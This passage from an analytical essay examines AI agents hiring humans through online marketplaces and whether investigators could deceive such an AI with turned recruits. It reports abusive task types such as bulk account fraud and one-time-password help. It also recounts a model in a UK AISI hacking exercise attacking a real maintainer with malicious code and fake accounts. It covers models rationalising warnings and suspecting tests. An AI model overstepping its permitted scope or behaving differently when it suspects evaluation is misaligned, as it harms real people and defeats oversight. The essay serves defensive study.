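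In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analysed the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software and 204 through the ordinary web page. Each researcher read every task separately and marked the ones that looked abusive. They settled their 24 disagreements by discussion and sorted the abuse into six classes.

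| Class of abuse | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Open email accounts in bulk for $12 to $15 each |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, with places for 500 people |
| Getting past login codes | 1 | Help with a one-time password for $60 |
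| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |

The study shows that software can hire people, but not that any AI was pursuing aims of its own. A person can also use the software channels, either directly or through a simple program. Some accounts were clearly automated. One posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, and others told workers to send results to an address that worked only on the poster's own computer. Mehta and Deshkumar had direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of an AI exceeding its instructions.

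The abuse figures are also uncertain. The classes add up to 35 tasks, but the researchers counted 51 abusive ones when they tested screening rules. Their definition was broad enough to include a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. More than half the tasks dated from the site's first five days, when people were presumably trying it out.

Few of the tasks seem to have led to paid work. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. One researcher followed an Instagram page, as a task required, and sent a screenshot, but the hirer never accepted the application or paid.

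### How recruits could cheat or betray an AI

An AI that pays workers when they send proof of a task gives them a reason to fake the proof. A worker could send an old photograph or describe a visit he never made, as Garbo did when he described Britain from Lisbon. The AI would have to notice the deception, but current models don't reliably recognise lies from text alone.

Recruits could also go to the police. If an AI hires 50 people and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The real figure could be much lower if the tasks seem innocent, since few people would report a request to phone a library. It could be higher if the AI asks for something frightening or doesn't pay.

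The police could then take over the recruit's account. They might need only a password and the earlier messages, and they would have no Morse touch to imitate. If the recruit was new, the AI would have nothing to compare the new messages with, just as London had nothing to compare Macalister's with. A cooperative recruit could also keep writing the messages himself.

The AI might hire one recruit to check on another. But if it saw only what its recruits sent, it couldn't tell whether the police had reached both, as the NKVD reached agents whom the Germans sent to Demyanov.

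### Rehearsing the story on a copy

Investigators who knew which model they were facing and could run a copy might test their false reports on it first, as an opponent could with an AI reviewer. MI5 had a similar advantage because it could learn from decrypts whether the Germans believed its agents, but only after the message had been sent. Investigators with a copy could find out beforehand and try as many versions as they liked. The copy would be less conclusive evidence, though, because it could only help predict what the original would do, whereas a decrypt recorded what a real officer had concluded.

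The nearest experiment to this followed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

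During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced such a summary from the moment just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary and let the model continue from it in a simulation with no internet access. They could add a fact, run the scene 25 times and see whether the model behaved differently, which is essentially what an investigator would do with a false report.

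The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

An investigator would therefore have to let a copy continue the task and watch what it did, rather than just ask it whether it believed a recruit. The copy might say that the recruit was probably a police informer while the original went on giving him work, or the reverse.

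A copy might also realise that it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of these replays because the model suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Investigators couldn't trust their results either if a copy reacted to signs of the simulation instead of the false report.

A false report that works in 90% of rehearsals may still fail when investigators use it on the original, which they can't reset afterwards. If the deception needs ten such reports and each succeeds or fails independently, all ten will work only about 35% of the time.

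The hardest requirement to meet may be the original AI's memory. AISI had a complete record of what Mythos 5 had seen and done, but a turned recruit could supply only his own conversation with the AI. If the AI ran on its developer's servers, the developer might have the full record, but could usually shut the AI down instead of deceiving it. Rehearsal would be most useful against an AI running on computers that investigators couldn't reach. If the AI's weights were publicly available, investigators could get an exact copy of the model, but they would have to guess what information the original had about its other recruits.

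### Why an AI might cope with bad recruits

An AI would often have evidence besides its recruits' messages. It might have access to a camera at the site or to payment records, and it could check some results online. For example, if it paid someone to open an email account, it could log in to check that it worked. A recruit could not fake that result, and police who had turned him would have to provide a working account to keep the AI's trust.

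Some tasks require hardly any trust. A worker who phones a library to ask its opening hours doesn't need to be loyal, and he can't reveal a plan he doesn't know. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only their own instructions, not the purpose behind them.

An AI could also tolerate losing more recruits than SOE could. The median price on RentAHuman in February was $25 per worker. If the loss from a failed hire is only a tenth of the gain from a successful one, the same arithmetic that put the limit for a parachute drop at 10% puts the limit for hiring a worker at a 91% risk of losing him.

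That calculation leaves out what the police could learn from him. His messages or payments might lead them to the AI itself. If the AI would lose 99 times as much from this as it would gain from the task, the task stops being worthwhile once the risk of being traced reaches 1%. The price of a recruit is therefore a poor guide to how many recruits an AI could safely lose. In the Netherlands, a notebook and a few arranged meetings did more damage than the loss of any one agent, and investigators would gain most from similar links between an AI's recruits.

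An AI could also compare each report with everything else it had received, but it might fail to use information it already had, as Luna, the shop manager, did when it forgot its own handbook.

### Whether suspicion of a trap would stop it

If the AI suspected that the police were running a recruit, it might stop giving him work, and it might well find reasons for suspicion. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an AI agent it had placed in an isolated test environment, had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its staff, despite precautions.

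But suspecting that a situation is artificial doesn't always make a model hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, so at least 21% of its runs included both. Mythos 5 tried to deliver such code in 60% of its runs.

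Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their own conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models rarely or never delivered the code. This may be because they suspected a test or because they are better behaved, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never delivered the code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles.

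An AI that thought a police trap was a simulation might carry on and give investigators more evidence, while one that thought it was a test of its behaviour might act innocently until the test was over. The experiments involved only hacking tasks and did not cover an AI that believed real police had turned a real recruit. If an AI declined a false recruit, investigators could not conclude that it was harmless.

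The experiments also suggest that an AI might explain away warnings, as human handlers did. Mythos 5 repeatedly argued that the maintainer was a character in the exercise, partly because his project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let the attack go on.

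Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as its attack proceeded. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs, and judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 and simulated in only one. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that allowed the model to finish its task. Blizard's explanations for Lauwers's missing check similarly allowed the operation to continue.

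An AI handler that reasoned this way might keep trusting a doubled recruit because it needed him. This is only a plausible extrapolation, since Mythos 5 was wrong about its target rather than a helper. The weakness may also be shrinking, because Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its released models.

### What defenders can rely on

The long deceptions of the past depended on controlling nearly all the opponent's channels, having time to build trust, and having true material to give away. Defenders might control the channels on a single marketplace if its owners cooperated, because the proof and the money pass through the site. But 18 of the 303 tasks already directed workers to contacts or payments elsewhere. An AI could also hire through several sites, and one honest recruit or one camera outside police control could contradict the false reports.

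They also might not have time to establish a deception, which can take months, before the job is done. B1A ran Garbo for two years before he sent his most important message, whereas the poster of the Barcelona task wanted the drink delivered the same evening.

Feed material would be harder still. An AI that checks results will expect some tasks to succeed, and the police can't let a dangerous task succeed to protect a recruit's reputation. They could allow harmless tasks and fake some of the others, as MI5 did at Hatfield. But somebody would need the authority to decide which tasks to allow and which to fake, as the Twenty Committee had in wartime.

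Defenders should therefore not count on deceiving a capable AI for long. A turned recruit could still help them without lying, because the AI's instructions would reveal its goals and what information it lacked, as a handler's questions to a double agent do.

Precautions are more dependable when they work whatever the AI believes. A laboratory supplier that verifies its customers, or a data centre that checks its visitors, can stop a recruit whether or not the AI trusts him. These checks also work against human criminals, so nobody has to first prove that an AI is behind the request.

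Marketplaces can screen tasks too. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging requests for bulk account creation, which caught all 51 tasks they counted as abusive and only one harmless task. That result overstates how well the rules would work elsewhere, because the researchers wrote them after classifying the same 303 tasks they tested them on. They also concede that a sophisticated poster could evade the rules.

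Recruits who report what they have seen may be the best source of warning, but they need a reason to be suspicious. In February, RentAHuman's records listed the poster as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all those posted through a software channel. The site could easily label the tasks posted through software correctly, but an AI that used the ordinary web page would still look like a person.
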